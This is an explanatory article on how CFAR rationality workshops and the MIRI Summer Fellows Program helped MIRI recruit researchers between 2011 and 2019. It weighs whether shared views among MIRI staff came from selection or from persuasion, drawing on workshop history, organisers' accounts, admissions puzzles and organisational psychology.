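# How CFAR workshops and AI risk programs recruited researchers for MIRI

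## MIRI, CFAR and the difference between selecting and persuading

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence. Between 2011 and 2020 it found many of its researchers and engineers at residential events run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), either alone or with MIRI. CFAR is a closely related nonprofit that teaches thinking skills. Some of the events were general rationality workshops that were not about AI. Others were summer programs and, from 2018, the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops, which dealt with AI directly.

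MIRI wanted staff who took seriously a set of views that many outsiders found strange. Recruits may already have held those views, in which case agreement inside MIRI came from selection, through who applied, who got in and who stayed. Or the events, and later the job, may have persuaded them. High agreement among staff is compatible with either process, and neither is evidence about whether the views are true.

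### Two organizations with people in common

MIRI began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* says it took its present name after its 2012 conference and moved in 2013 from public outreach toward mathematical research. MIRI (2025), however, describes technical research as its main focus from 2000 until about 2022, when it turned to public warnings and policy work. Its staff was largest in 2020, the last year of the recruiting route described here.

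CFAR developed in 2011 and 2012 as an indirect way to work on AI risk. Anna Salamon, one of its founders, had worked at MIRI since 2008, according to a magazine profile quoted in Issa Rice and Vipul Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. Salamon (2025) recalls in *What's going on at CFAR?* that she took up the work at the suggestion of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and best-known writer. The two organizations never fully separated. In 2018 Salamon was president of CFAR, sat on MIRI's board and helped run MIRI's recruiting events.

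A CFAR workshop lasts four and a half days and gathers about 25 guests and a dozen staff and volunteers for classes, practice and conversation. Salamon writes that roughly 1,900 people have attended a program at least that long. She also writes that most of CFAR's donations from 2012 to 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help with AI risk in some other way. So CFAR had a financial reason to keep recruiting, though many of its guests came for help with their own plans and habits. CFAR stopped holding workshops in 2020 but has since resumed. *Upcoming CFAR workshop September 30th to October 4th SF Bay* (2026) advertised a revised version of the old program.

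### Why ordinary hiring worked badly

For most of the decade MIRI had one main research program, and it suited very few people. In *2018 Update*, a long appeal for recruits, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that until recently MIRI had known how to speed up its research only with a "relatively atypical" breed of mathematician, and had required an extremely close match in research taste (Soares, 2018). That kind of taste does not show on a CV, and MIRI's field lacked the usual academic ways of displaying it. Soares complained that no AI venue existed for a paper whose achievement was to make its authors somewhat less confused, and he guessed that most outsiders would see the work as being of academic interest but no practical use.

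In 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of keeping most new results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. The first drawback Soares listed was that MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate researchers, since publishing less meant fewer chances to try out collaborations. A programmer who accepted a job offer would have to move to Berkeley for a project whose technical details MIRI would not describe in public.

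Money was a smaller obstacle by then. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) reported spending of about $3.75 million, up from $2.1 million the year before, and listed recruitment among the main uses of the extra money. The new research also needed software engineers, whose skills MIRI called "a lot easier to hire for." Even so, by the time of the review in May 2019, MIRI had added three of the ten research staff it had aimed to add by the end of that year, and it now expected to add six to eight.

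Spending several days together could ease some of these problems. MIRI staff could watch a candidate reason about an unfamiliar question, and the candidate could hear the case for MIRI's work from the people doing it. Soares accordingly listed workshops, the summer program, internships and ordinary job applications among the ways into MIRI.

### The house worldview

The views common at MIRI have three layers. A person can accept one and reject the others, and the programs may have affected each layer differently.

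The risk layer is the belief that advanced AI poses a grave and fairly near danger. MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015) bases this belief on the premises that humans have a general ability to solve problems across very different domains, and that machines could come to exceed that ability by a wide margin. It argues that such machines would shape the future, much as humans have reshaped the environments of other species. It also argues that they would not be beneficial by default, because a system can understand what people want without having been built to pursue it. MIRI presented objections to each claim. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that humans have only a collection of special-purpose modules, and MIRI replied that people readily master fields utterly foreign to their ancestors. MIRI considered the claim about shaping the future the most uncertain of the four, because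 it depends on whether an AI system could gain a decisive advantage over humanity instead of having to trade with it.

The "fairly near" part of this layer changed over time. In 2015 MIRI's researchers tended to lack strong beliefs about timing, beyond thinking that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff now thought earlier dates more likely than they had before, partly because AI research had become visibly more exciting and better funded. Soares wrote in 2018 that haste was essential but that colleagues still disagreed about timelines. By 2025 MIRI was quoting, as its considered position, a prediction from Yudkowsky and Soares's book that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Somebody who joined in 2015 and held the 2018 view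 three years later had changed their mind after being hired. Selection cannot explain that change, but progress in AI or the influence of colleagues might.

On the technical side, MIRI thought alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, was hard because the subject still lacked its basic concepts. Soares called the remedy "deconfusion," meaning reaching the point where one can think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example was infinity, which confused able mathematicians in 1700 but need not confuse a student today, because later mathematicians worked out the concepts and passed them on. MIRI hoped to do the same for "optimization" and for "aiming" a powerful optimizer at a chosen task. Its showpiece was logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has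 not yet proved. Soares thought that even very successful work on making existing systems more robust would leave an advanced system built on similar principles too opaque to align.

Many people accepted the danger but rejected this diagnosis. Soares recommended the safety teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, as good places to work, and those teams had their own research programs. Salamon, a MIRI board member, told him that MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane" without the concept of deconfusion.

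The reasoning layer concerns how to think about such questions. It includes a taste for foundations and a willingness to act on long abstract arguments when experiments can offer only weak support. Soares conceded that, for now, outsiders would have to judge MIRI's progress mostly on such arguments. Most of the background reading he suggested to newcomers was by Yudkowsky, namely his collected essays on rationality, his book on how institutions fail, and his Harry Potter novel. Soares also suggested ordinary CFAR workshops.

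A summer program might therefore admit only students who already worry about advanced AI and enjoy abstract argument, then teach them MIRI's diagnosis of the technical problem. Asking its graduates only whether they worry about AI would miss what the program taught them, because they were worried before they arrived.

### Where each process can act

Selection can begin well before anyone applies. Soares observed that many people who come across MIRI's writing find its outlook silly or wrong and never become interested. Some of those who keep reading apply, and the wording of an advertisement can narrow the group further. MIRI's *May 2017 Newsletter* (2017), for example, sought programmers "passionate about MIRI's mission." Admission also selects people, though not always by belief. The stated criterion for the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops was technical ability. When hiring, MIRI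 looked for shared research taste, and in 2018 it relaxed this requirement from an extremely close match to a fairly close one. Once hired, people who disagree may leave sooner than others.

Organizers also select people by choosing whom to pay attention to. Salamon recalls that the guests she thought most worth attention and a return invitation were mainly those likely to donate or help build the community, and those who might do good AI safety work, which to her meant having mathematical or programming skill and "thinking in MIRI-ish ways." She wrote this as self-criticism in a post asking for donations to a reformed CFAR. The appeal gave her a reason to criticize the old CFAR, but her admission is specific and reflects badly on her, so it deserves some weight.

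The programs also have several opportunities to persuade participants. The curriculum can present arguments and give people practice in a way of reasoning, and the social setting can influence them as much. Salamon says that CFAR tuned its workshops to create conditions in which people could "update deeply" and make friends, and that guests became able, at least briefly, to reconsider things they had taken for granted, including their career paths. People who visit repeatedly have time to get used to an idea between conversations. Employees are exposed the longest, and under the 2018 secrecy policy MIRI's researchers could discuss much of their work only with one another, which probably gave colleagues' opinions more influence.

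The same four-day workshop can both persuade guests and help select among them. A late conversation about AI may persuade a guest, and it also lets the instructor see which guests find the subject gripping.

Soares described both selection and persuasion. He wrote that many of MIRI's staff "came in with" a taste for understanding the foundations of the universe, and he pointed to the number with backgrounds in physics. This is an example of selection on the reasoning layer. He also wrote that many of those who ended up finding MIRI convincing had at first thought it weird or wrong, and changed their minds after months or years of its worldview "slowly rubbing off on them." Without knowing how many others had the same exposure and stayed unconvinced, it's impossible to say how persuasive that exposure was.

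### Two general accounts from organizational psychology

Benjamin Schneider's article *The People Make the Place* (1987) proposed that workplaces become like-minded through a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. People seek out organizations that seem to suit them, the organizations choose the applicants who fit, and employees who fit badly leave. Each cycle narrows the range of people inside without anybody having to change. AURA Lab's *Attraction-Selection-Attrition Framework*, a university teaching page, extends the model to online communities, where the equivalents are who feels welcome, who gets in and who stops logging on. This fits MIRI because much of its audience first encountered its ideas online.

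The evidence for the attraction step is limited. *Do People Make the Place?* reports an early experiment in which subjects received job offers from two organizations and accepted one. The two groups differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured. Those needs are general personality traits, however, whereas MIRI announced an unusual belief and invited people who shared it. Attraction may well be stronger when it is based on something so explicit.

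The rival account is socialization, in which newcomers take on the values of the place they join. In *Matching People and Organizations* (1991), Jennifer Chatman followed 171 new auditors at eight large American accounting firms. Those who were socialized most vigorously came to fit their firm's values better. Recruits whose values matched on arrival also adjusted faster, so both processes operated in the same firms. Chatman could separate them because she had measured the recruits' values when they started.

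### An invented example

Suppose that 100 people attend a workshop. Fifty already share the organization's worldview and 50 are sceptics, and the workshop persuades 10 of the sceptics. The organization then hires six of the 60 believers (one in 10) and one of the 40 remaining sceptics. Six of the seven hires, or 86%, share its worldview.

Suppose the workshop had persuaded nobody. At the same hiring rates, the organization would on average hire five of the 50 believers and 1.25 of the 50 sceptics, so 80% of its hires would be believers.

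| Share of hires who agree | Hiring ignores belief | Believers four times as likely to be hired |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop persuades nobody | 50% | 80% |
| Workshop persuades 10 of the 50 sceptics | 60% | 86% |

The odds that a hire agrees equal the odds that an attendee agrees by the end of the workshop, multiplied by how many times more likely a believer is to be hired than a sceptic. Persuading 10 sceptics raises the odds among attendees from 1 to 1.5. Believers are 4 times more likely to be hired, so the odds among hires are 6 to 1, or 86%. An outsider who surveys the staff sees only this combined effect. The staff would also be 86% believers if the workshop had persuaded 36 of the 50 sceptics and hiring had ignored belief.

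The example overstates the role of selection because it leaves out how the 50 believers formed their views. Yudkowsky's essays may have persuaded some of them, in which case the workshop selected people whom someone in the same circle had already persuaded.

### Evidence that could tell the two apart

The most direct evidence would be a record of what people believed before they attended, with separate questions for each layer. The record has to be made beforehand because people who have changed their minds often misremember what they used to think. In the mixed case above, one in six of the hires who agree would be a convert. If the workshop had persuaded 36 sceptics and hiring ignored belief, about four in ten would be converts.

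Among rejected applicants, those who narrowly missed a place are the best comparison group. If they moved toward MIRI's view as fast as attendees did, the cause was probably something other than the program, perhaps the AI progress that had shifted the views of MIRI's own senior staff by 2017. If attendees moved much further, that would be evidence that the program influenced them. Applicants who fell far short are a less useful comparison because they may have differed from attendees in ability or commitment from the start.

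Attendees who never joined MIRI may be the most useful group to study, because hiring did not select them for their agreement. In the invented cases, 48% of them would hold the house view with selection alone, 58% with the modest persuasion of the main example, and 86%, the same as among staff, with strong persuasion and hiring that ignored views. Surveying them some years later would also show whether any change had lasted. But people who have lost interest in AI risk are less likely to answer a survey about it, so a low response rate could make a workshop look more persuasive than it was.

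## 2011 to 2014: rationality workshops as an indirect route to AI risk work

The workshops began because it was hard to persuade people about AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky had found over the years that people struggled to think clearly about the subject and often dismissed it, according to a 2016 New York Times article by Jennifer Kahn that the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* quotes. In 2011 Anna Salamon volunteered to find a way to overcome this.

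Her answer was to teach reasoning in general, in the hope that capable people who learned to think better would come to take AI risk seriously even if nobody pressed them to. This assumes that most people who dismissed the danger were making mistakes. If the arguments were weak, the same training ought to have produced better-informed sceptics. The conclusions that clear-headed newcomers reached were therefore, in principle, a test of MIRI's case as well as of the teaching.

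### The two camps of 2011

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, advertised two residential programs on LessWrong, the discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays. The Singularity Institute's *Rationality Boot Camp* (2011) described the longer one, which was to last ten weeks, without mentioning AI. Participants would meditate, cook, attend lectures and exercise together six days a week. They would practice betting at the right odds and learn to draw so that they would notice details better. To build social courage, they would make requests they knew people would refuse. The organizers planned to compare exercises by trying different ones on different participants. Some of the group would finish the summer at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert.

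One reader calculated that ten weeks on an army training schedule came to 660 hours, and advised the organizers to try a single week first. The house they had rented for the boot camp came with a free week at the start, which Salamon used for a shorter camp in Berkeley from May 28 to June 4. The Singularity Institute's *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* explicitly set aside three of its 16 planned sessions for existential risk, meaning threats that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Those three would cover AI, other dangers and what people could do about them. Another eight were on rationality and five on social skills, including body language and dress.

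The institute paid for room, board and tuition. Salamon said that reducing existential risk required "more rational, effective people," who might train as researchers, give money or use their influence in other ways. When a donor asked how graduates would reduce existential risk, another reader answered that anyone who benefited from the camp would be far more likely to donate for the rest of their life. A third reader disliked the idea of running a program to raise money.

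The minicamp drew 112 applications for just over 20 places. Salamon and her colleagues interviewed the more promising applicants and favored those who had never stayed with the institute, because they wanted to meet new people. Belief in AI risk was not a stated requirement, but Salamon especially encouraged people who were trying to work out how to reduce existential risk. Participants who later wrote about the camp on LessWrong remembered a mixed group. By one account, very few were strongly committed to existential risk, many were strongly sceptical of it, and several had come out of curiosity after reading things like Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. Another participant, who had been wary of the institute, thought the instructors went almost too lightly on the subject.

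If those recollections are right, the first minicamp was small but included sceptics, so it was a reasonable place to try persuading people.

### From camps to CFAR

During the boot camp, the institute was already setting up a separate organization, which became CFAR. Its legal papers date from July 2011 and use the name Feynman Foundation. The organizers announced the present name in May 2012. *Center for Applied Rationality*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, lists Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as the founders.

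All four taught at three further minicamps in 2012, along with Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute. The title no longer included the words "existential risk". Anna Salamon's *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012) mentions the subject only as an optional topic for individual meetings. The organizers also offered to connect interested people with institute staff to discuss how best to give money away.

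| | 2011 minicamp | 2011 boot camp | 2012 minicamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One week | Ten weeks | Two of three days, one of eight |
| Price | Free, apart from travel | Free, including airfare | $650 or $1,500 |
| Yudkowsky's essays | 20 suggested | Some required | 15 suggested |
| Existential risk in the announced plan | Three of 16 sessions | Absent | Optional individual meetings |

Participants now paid, but their fees did not cover the costs. Each workshop occupied about five full-time staff for more than a month, and most of them earned $3,000 a month. Charging probably also changed the audience. In 2011 the institute was spending its own money to find people who could help with its mission, whereas someone who pays $1,500 expects something useful whether or not the mission appeals to them.

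Salamon also urged anyone who might want to teach or design classes for the new organization to attend, because she hoped to find "some good hires there." The jobs were in running workshops, not AI research.

CFAR ran seven mainline workshops in 2013 and nine in 2014, including its first in Europe. At about 25 guests each, that would be roughly 400 people over the two years. In October 2014 it tried a cheaper version lasting a day and a half. It also ran a summer program in mathematics and rationality for high school students, starting in August 2012.

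### What the classes taught

Much of the 2012 curriculum covered techniques for everyday decisions. Participants practiced Fermi calculations, which are rough estimates built from simple quantities, and applied Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. A popular exercise from the first minicamp was on the value of information, or how much it is worth spending to find something out before making a choice. An organizer said participants learned the calculation and then practiced noticing how much a decision cost, how long its effects lasted and how often it came up.

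These skills do bear on AI risk. Someone used to multiplying small probabilities by large stakes may give more attention to an unlikely catastrophe, and someone comfortable with rough estimates may be less inclined to dismiss a question because nobody can measure the answer. But the same habits can lead someone to work on malaria, find a better job or estimate that the danger from AI is low. Almost a year after the 2011 minicamp, one participant reported that he dressed better, felt more relaxed among strangers and made better decisions at Valve, the video game company where he worked. He had also deliberately changed how he felt about having children, after his wife said she wanted them.

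Leah Libresco, an instructor and curriculum developer at CFAR for a year around 2013, used to tell people that she taught "defensive driving for your brain." She meant using one's reasoning tools well and avoiding situations in which one reasons badly. She hoped guests would leave more comfortable with uncertainty, more willing to try small things that would probably fail, and able to examine conflicting desires without simply overruling them, but she did not list any conclusions about AI among these goals.

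Libresco could tell that some of her colleagues worked at CFAR because they thought it was the best thing they could do about existential risk. That was not her reason, and she says it therefore had much less influence on how she thought about the curriculum, whom to recruit and what counted as a good result. She was writing more than a decade later, in reply to Salamon's 2025 account of CFAR, but she had no obvious stake in either version of its purpose. Her account also helps explain how one workshop could be both a general course in thinking and a recruiting effort, since two instructors could teach the same class while hoping for different things from the people in it.

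So if the workshops changed minds about AI, the main direct cause was probably contact with the instructors rather than the classes, at least after 2011. Guests shared meals, lodging and evening activities with instructors who included some of the people most worried about AI, and could ask them about it privately. Those conversations may have persuaded guests with good arguments, or the contact may have made an odd belief seem normal because clever, likeable people held it. Salamon's theory depends on the arguments being the main cause, but either process would produce a guest who now worries about AI.

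The only early measurements were participants' own ratings of the 2011 minicamp, which did not cover recruitment. Participants filled in an anonymous survey at the end of the camp, and Salamon published the answers she considered most relevant. On a scale from zero to ten, the median answer was 10 for being glad to have come, 9 for enjoying the other participants' company, and 7 for having become better at reasoning. The median was 7.5 for whether their lives would go significantly differently because of the camp, which surprised Salamon more than any other result.

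None of the published questions concerned AI. Participants gave their scores at the end of an intense week, and there was no comparison group. One reader pointed out that people are poor judges of such experiences so soon afterwards and may not want to seem disloyal to new friends. Another worried that outsiders would be reminded of a marketing seminar or a Christian retreat. When somebody asked for negative comments, Salamon posted the participants' complaints in full. The survey is decent evidence that people liked the camp and expected it to matter to them, but it can't show whether any of the sceptics had become less sceptical.

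### Yudkowsky's essays as a filter

Nearly everyone who applied to the early camps had probably come across Yudkowsky's ideas already. The organizers advertised on LessWrong and told newcomers to prepare by reading from the Sequences, his long series of essays on how to think. The boot camp was the strictest, since its organizers could assign particular essays to applicants and turn away anyone who arrived without having read them. The minicamp organizers said in their announcements only that the material would make sense after 20 essays, or 15 the following year.

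The 15 essays on probability and self-deception selected for people who were receptive to the group's way of reasoning. Somebody who finds Yudkowsky's manner of argument tiresome is unlikely to read 15 of his essays and then spend a week practicing it with strangers. The essays alone would not make anybody believe in AI risk, and the sceptics at the first minicamp suggest that they often didn't. Participants saw the camp as a continuation of the reading. David Jones, who attended in 2011, wrote that it felt as though the best parts of the Sequences now had exercises attached.

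The essays had also served the same purpose as the workshops for some time. In *On saving the world*, Nate Soares describes noticing that Yudkowsky kept covering subjects that looked irrelevant to his real point, so that readers would not reject that point without considering it. Salamon likewise planned to teach people to think first and bring up AI later. Some readers would have accepted the conclusion before they applied to a camp. Others would have come to trust Yudkowsky without accepting it, and they were presumably the easiest people for a workshop to persuade.

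### How Nate Soares came to agree with MIRI

Soares wrote an unusually detailed account of the order in which his views changed. At 14 he learned how the American government worked, was appalled at how badly designed it was, and resolved to save the world. He spent most of the next decade on plans for a better social system. He studied economics and computer science, tried three start-ups and became a software engineer at Google. He also built a website in his spare time to put people in a more rational frame of mind, and while researching it he kept finding LessWrong articles that made his points better than he had.

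At first he read only the essays on ideas he already held. It took him a while to read the others, and longer to see that their author, Yudkowsky, had a cause of his own. When he took in the argument about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves rapidly until it far exceeds human ability, he felt he had lost ten years of work. He knew he was biased because Yudkowsky had introduced him to the subject, so he spent many months trying to return to a neutral position and reason from the beginning. By July 2013 he agreed with MIRI's conclusions.

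Soares does not mention a workshop in his account of changing his mind. He then studied mostly logic, decision theory and mathematics textbooks, because he now wanted to work on the problem himself. For people at that stage, MIRI's own mathematics research workshops, where visitors worked on its technical problems, were a more direct route than CFAR. There MIRI could see whether someone was able to do the research, which it could not learn from a Fermi calculation exercise. By June 2015 Soares was MIRI's new executive director.

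Less than two years before he took charge of MIRI, he changed his mind about what mattered most in the world, a change the essays had started. For the risk layer, then, he was persuaded before MIRI had any chance to select him. But anyone who met him at an event after July 2013 and noticed how well he fitted in would have been observing selection.

Before he read the Sequences, Soares already held most of the premises that Yudkowsky's argument needed, which is why, in his words, "everything clicked." He believed that society routinely fails at important tasks and that little can hold back a strong intelligence. Programming had taught him to dislike arbitrary design choices, and he was used to following long arguments to conclusions that other people found absurd. He had a vague idea that an AI would seek out good values, but says he gave it up easily because he was a moral relativist.

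Other LessWrong readers reacted differently. One, who read much of the site in the summer of 2011, could see how misaligned AI might end everything but did not become a recruit. This reader was already devoted to global health and did not want another cause competing for money, could not tell what MIRI was doing or how it would help, and felt little in common with what seemed to be a crowd of Californian men in technology.

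Like other converts, Soares told his story after he had changed sides, and he warned that it left out much of his doubt and made him sound more single-minded than he had been. Memories can also change within days. In *The first four days* (2011), a blog post from the boot camp, John Faben wrote on a Sunday about classes held between Wednesday and Friday, and he thought he had probably already edited his memories to make a better story. Soares's dates and order of events are probably more reliable than his explanation of why the argument convinced him.

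His route also shows that CFAR didn't need to do much persuading to be useful to MIRI. If reading had already convinced a few hundred scattered people, a workshop could help by bringing some of them to Berkeley, where MIRI's staff could meet them. CFAR kept its official purpose general until December 2016, when it announced its new focus on AI safety.

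## 2015 to 2019: the MIRI Summer Fellows Program

While CFAR still described its purpose in general terms, it ran a program for MIRI that was openly about AI, the MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP). Mathematicians and programmers spent two to three weeks learning CFAR's techniques, studying MIRI's research problems and working on them with its staff. Unlike guests at mainline workshops, who might never have thought about AI, anyone who set aside three weeks for this program was at least curious about the subject. Participants were therefore less likely to need persuading that AI was dangerous than that MIRI had understood the danger correctly.

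### Five summers

According to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Anna Salamon announced the first program on LessWrong on April 28, 2015. It ran from July 7 to July 26. In *An Astounding Year* (2015), MIRI linked the program to a conference in Puerto Rico earlier that year, which it had expected to create momentum for work on AI safety. The organizers admitted that the program was a last-minute idea and said they would go ahead only if they found at least 14 good participants. One reader pointed out that most people need far more than ten weeks' notice to take three weeks off. Another suspected that the best candidates would already have plans, but an organizer replied that the number and quality of applications looked good. The short notice probably still favored students, people with flexible jobs and regular readers of LessWrong.

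Participants paid nothing, and CFAR offered help with travel to those in exceptional need. One of the program's defenders later implied that it had cost less than $100,000. Some of that may have come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, which gave CFAR $111,757 in 2015 for a workshop for "45 of the most promising AI students". The timeline says it is unclear whether that workshop was MSFP.

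The program also helped CFAR raise money. In July 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, awarded CFAR just over $1 million for two years. It wrote in *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* that the 2015 program appeared to have succeeded in recruiting researchers for MIRI. It also had doubts about CFAR's management and saw only limited improvement over the previous two years, except possibly in MSFP.

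The second edition, in June 2016, was smaller. MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) offered free room and board, and described a research retreat where staff and "potential collaborators" could get to know each other. Fourteen people came, among them undergraduates, startup founders and assistant professors. As MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) describes it, the 16-day program had four phases:

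- four days of CFAR classes
- two days on MIRI's research agenda
- three days of joint work on research topics
- three days of other activities, including forecasting practice, individual talks with MIRI researchers and planning for later collaborations

The fellows had a day off after the first phase and another after the third. Four of the 12 working days went to CFAR's material and only two to formal teaching of MIRI's agenda, though the fellows would have learned more about the agenda while working with MIRI's researchers.

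MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, also ran a separate 22-day colloquium for established scientists that summer. More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended its 17 talks, including one by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. Many of the talks were about the speakers' own research, whereas the fellows program taught new researchers MIRI's agenda to help them contribute to it. These newcomers were probably easier to influence than the established scientists, whose views were more settled.

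MIRI called the 2019 program its fifth annual one, so there must have been one in 2017. The 2018 program was named the AI Summer Fellows Program (AISFP) in an announcement by an organizer who posts as colm, *AI Summer Fellows Program* (2018). It ran for 18 days, from June 27 to July 14, at Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. It had 20 to 24 places, and CFAR instructors and MIRI researchers staffed it. One reader wanted to attend but could not because the dates clashed with three major AI conferences. An organizer explained that academic calendars and staff availability had left little choice of dates. The clash may have kept away some people who already had careers in machine learning, but it would have mattered much less to a mathematician.

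The 2019 program ran from August 9 to 24 at CFAR's own venue in Bodega Bay. CFAR (2019) counted 31 participants, more than twice as many as in 2016. Fellows tried doing research and practiced "double crux," in which two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. They spent part of the time exploring whatever interested or confused them. MIRI asked them to stay on site throughout and to avoid large deadlines just afterwards.

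### The stated aims

In 2018 and 2019 the organizers listed four areas in which they hoped to improve participants "as far as possible."

| Area | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking skills | CFAR's techniques, from both introductory and advanced workshops | Understanding what drives one's own thinking, so as to allow for biases and blind spots |
| Reasoning about AI | Clear thinking about the foundations of AI and other philosophical puzzles | Deconfusion, and asking what supports a prediction about AI |
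| Knowledge of the field | Forecasting AI and the effects of work on alignment | The main disagreements among leading researchers, and the assumptions behind them |
| Research | Technical work, with short courses in reflection, logical uncertainty and decision theory | Finding good questions, making progress on them and explaining the results |

The topics of the three short courses in 2018 were taken directly from MIRI's agenda: reflection, logical uncertainty and decision theory. Reflection here means the study of how a system can reason reliably about itself. MIRI's work on logical induction addressed logical uncertainty. MIRI worked on decision theory because the standard accounts of rational choice give strange answers when other agents can predict the chooser's decision.

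In 2019 MIRI promised "a breadth-first grounding in the MIRI perspective on AI safety," meaning a survey of the whole subject before any part in depth. MIRI did not define the perspective, but judging by the rest of the announcement, the phrase mostly referred to MIRI's account of the technical problem. Deconfusion was MIRI's own name for its method. Compared with the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops, the organizers said, MSFP was aimed more at people interested in embedded agency, a group of problems central to MIRI's mathematical research. Fellows were also supposed to learn the arguments for rival views and why a question that looks urgent under one set of assumptions can look unimportant under another.

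The organizers presumably expected participants to believe already that advanced AI is dangerous, since none of the program's aims was to convince them of it. They taught MIRI's view of the technical problem alongside competing views. The part of MIRI's worldview about reasoning got the most attention, since two of the four areas each year were about how to think. The second area in 2018 covered the skills taught in Yudkowsky's Sequences. Organizers of the early camps had assigned some of those essays as preparation.

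After someone called the 2015 program a resounding success, one of that year's fellows objected that it was not clear anyone had gained new skills. The fellow described people learning about new ideas, using skills they already had, making friends and "becoming convinced of various positions," and thought this was more than enough to explain why MIRI had hired some of them. The person who had praised the program conceded that it had not developed skill in the median participant, but said it had succeeded by having large effects on a few people. If the fellow was right, the program was better at persuading than at training. But this is one person's impression of a group, and the fellow did not say which positions people had come to hold.

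### Getting in

The organizers of the 2015 program wanted participants with mathematical aptitude and knowledge but set no formal prerequisites. They expected some to know the Sequences or CFAR's techniques well and others to be new to them, and they planned for participants to teach each other. Applicants signed up online for an admissions interview, and the sign-up took about two minutes.

The organizers also said that they could not have planned the program a year earlier, because AI risk had not yet entered the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public without seeming outlandish. A reader doubted that this change mattered, guessing that most of those who wanted to attend had been interested in AI risk before it became respectable. An organizer replied that "the high-math community" seemed to contain many people who were interested now but would have been harder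 to interest before, and that some of them had applied. CFAR could also now run such a program without hurting its appeal to a wider audience.

The reader and the organizer could both have been right, since the organizer did not claim that the new arrivals were a majority. But the mathematicians the organizer had in mind already considered the subject worth thinking about before the program began, because public opinion had changed. Some of the persuasion MIRI needed had therefore happened outside its own circle and Yudkowsky's readership.

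By 2019 the admission process had more steps and was less rushed. Applications closed on March 31, MIRI staff interviewed finalists once or twice by video call, and applicants received decisions by the end of April. MIRI's *MSFP 2019 participant application* said the organizers wanted a sense of each applicant "as a person and as a thinker." It asked about technical background, research interests and a time when the applicant had been wrong. Many of the questions were optional.

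Two were puzzles. In one, the applicant has two identical bags, one holding two red marbles and the other holding one red and three blue. The applicant picks a bag without looking, draws a red marble from it, and must work out how likely a second marble from the same bag is to be red. The chance of drawing red first is 100% from the all-red bag and 25% from the mixed one. The red marble therefore makes the all-red bag four times as likely as the mixed one, which is a probability of 80%. The mixed bag would have no red marbles left, so the chance that the second marble is red is also 80%. The puzzle applies Bayes' theorem, which the early camps had taught.

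The other puzzle had more to do with taste. In an infinite universe, infinitely many beings flip a coin and see heads, infinitely many see tails, and infinitely many see the coin land on its side. Does each of them have a one in three chance of seeing the coin on its side? No, because we can't work out how often each result occurs from three infinite counts. Plenty of able programmers would find the question silly, but somebody who enjoyed it would probably enjoy the rest of the program. The organizers had named this kind of reasoning among their aims the year before.

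MIRI also asked applicants to explain embedded agency as they would to a bright middle schooler. The term refers to the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, unlike a video game player, who is outside the game. The question favored applicants who had read MIRI's research or were willing to look the term up, but it didn't require them to agree with the research.

The form asked applicants for a technical claim that they disputed or found poorly justified. MIRI suggested nine people who might have made such a claim, including Yudkowsky and Scott Garrabrant from MIRI and researchers with different approaches, such as Russell and Paul Christiano. The organizers wrote that much of the program's value came from "constructive intellectual disagreement", so an applicant could have made a good impression by finding a flaw in one of Yudkowsky's arguments. Still, all nine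 had worked on making AI safe. MIRI said that the list was incomplete, but it did not suggest anyone known for thinking that worry about AI risk was misplaced.

The application form had no question about whether applicants believed in AI risk, though it may have come up in the interviews. The question was probably unnecessary, because the advertisement invited people "with a serious interest in making technical progress on the problem of AI alignment," and few people who thought the problem imaginary would have applied. MIRI therefore selected applicants for technical ability and a style of reasoning, and relied mostly on self-selection for belief in AI risk.

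### Visitors and writing days

Christiano and Andrew Critch visited in 2019 to present their own research agendas. Critch had co-founded CFAR and worked as a researcher at MIRI, so Christiano's visit is better evidence that the fellows heard a real alternative. Christiano favored what he called prosaic alignment, which means working out how to make AI safe assuming developers will build it by scaling up existing methods. Many people at MIRI thought this approach was very unlikely to succeed. But Christiano was also working to prevent disaster from advanced AI, so he could dispute MIRI's technical views without questioning its purpose.

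On July 10, 2018, the organizers gave everyone at the program a day to write posts for the AI Alignment Forum, a site where alignment researchers discuss their work. Ben Pace's collection *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (2019) contains 28 posts. The organizers held another writing day on August 22, 2019, and Pace's *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (2019) contains 32 more posts, not counting the announcement. MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) recommended some of these and called the program very successful. By then MIRI was keeping most of its own new results private, so the fellows were publishing more freely than MIRI's staff.

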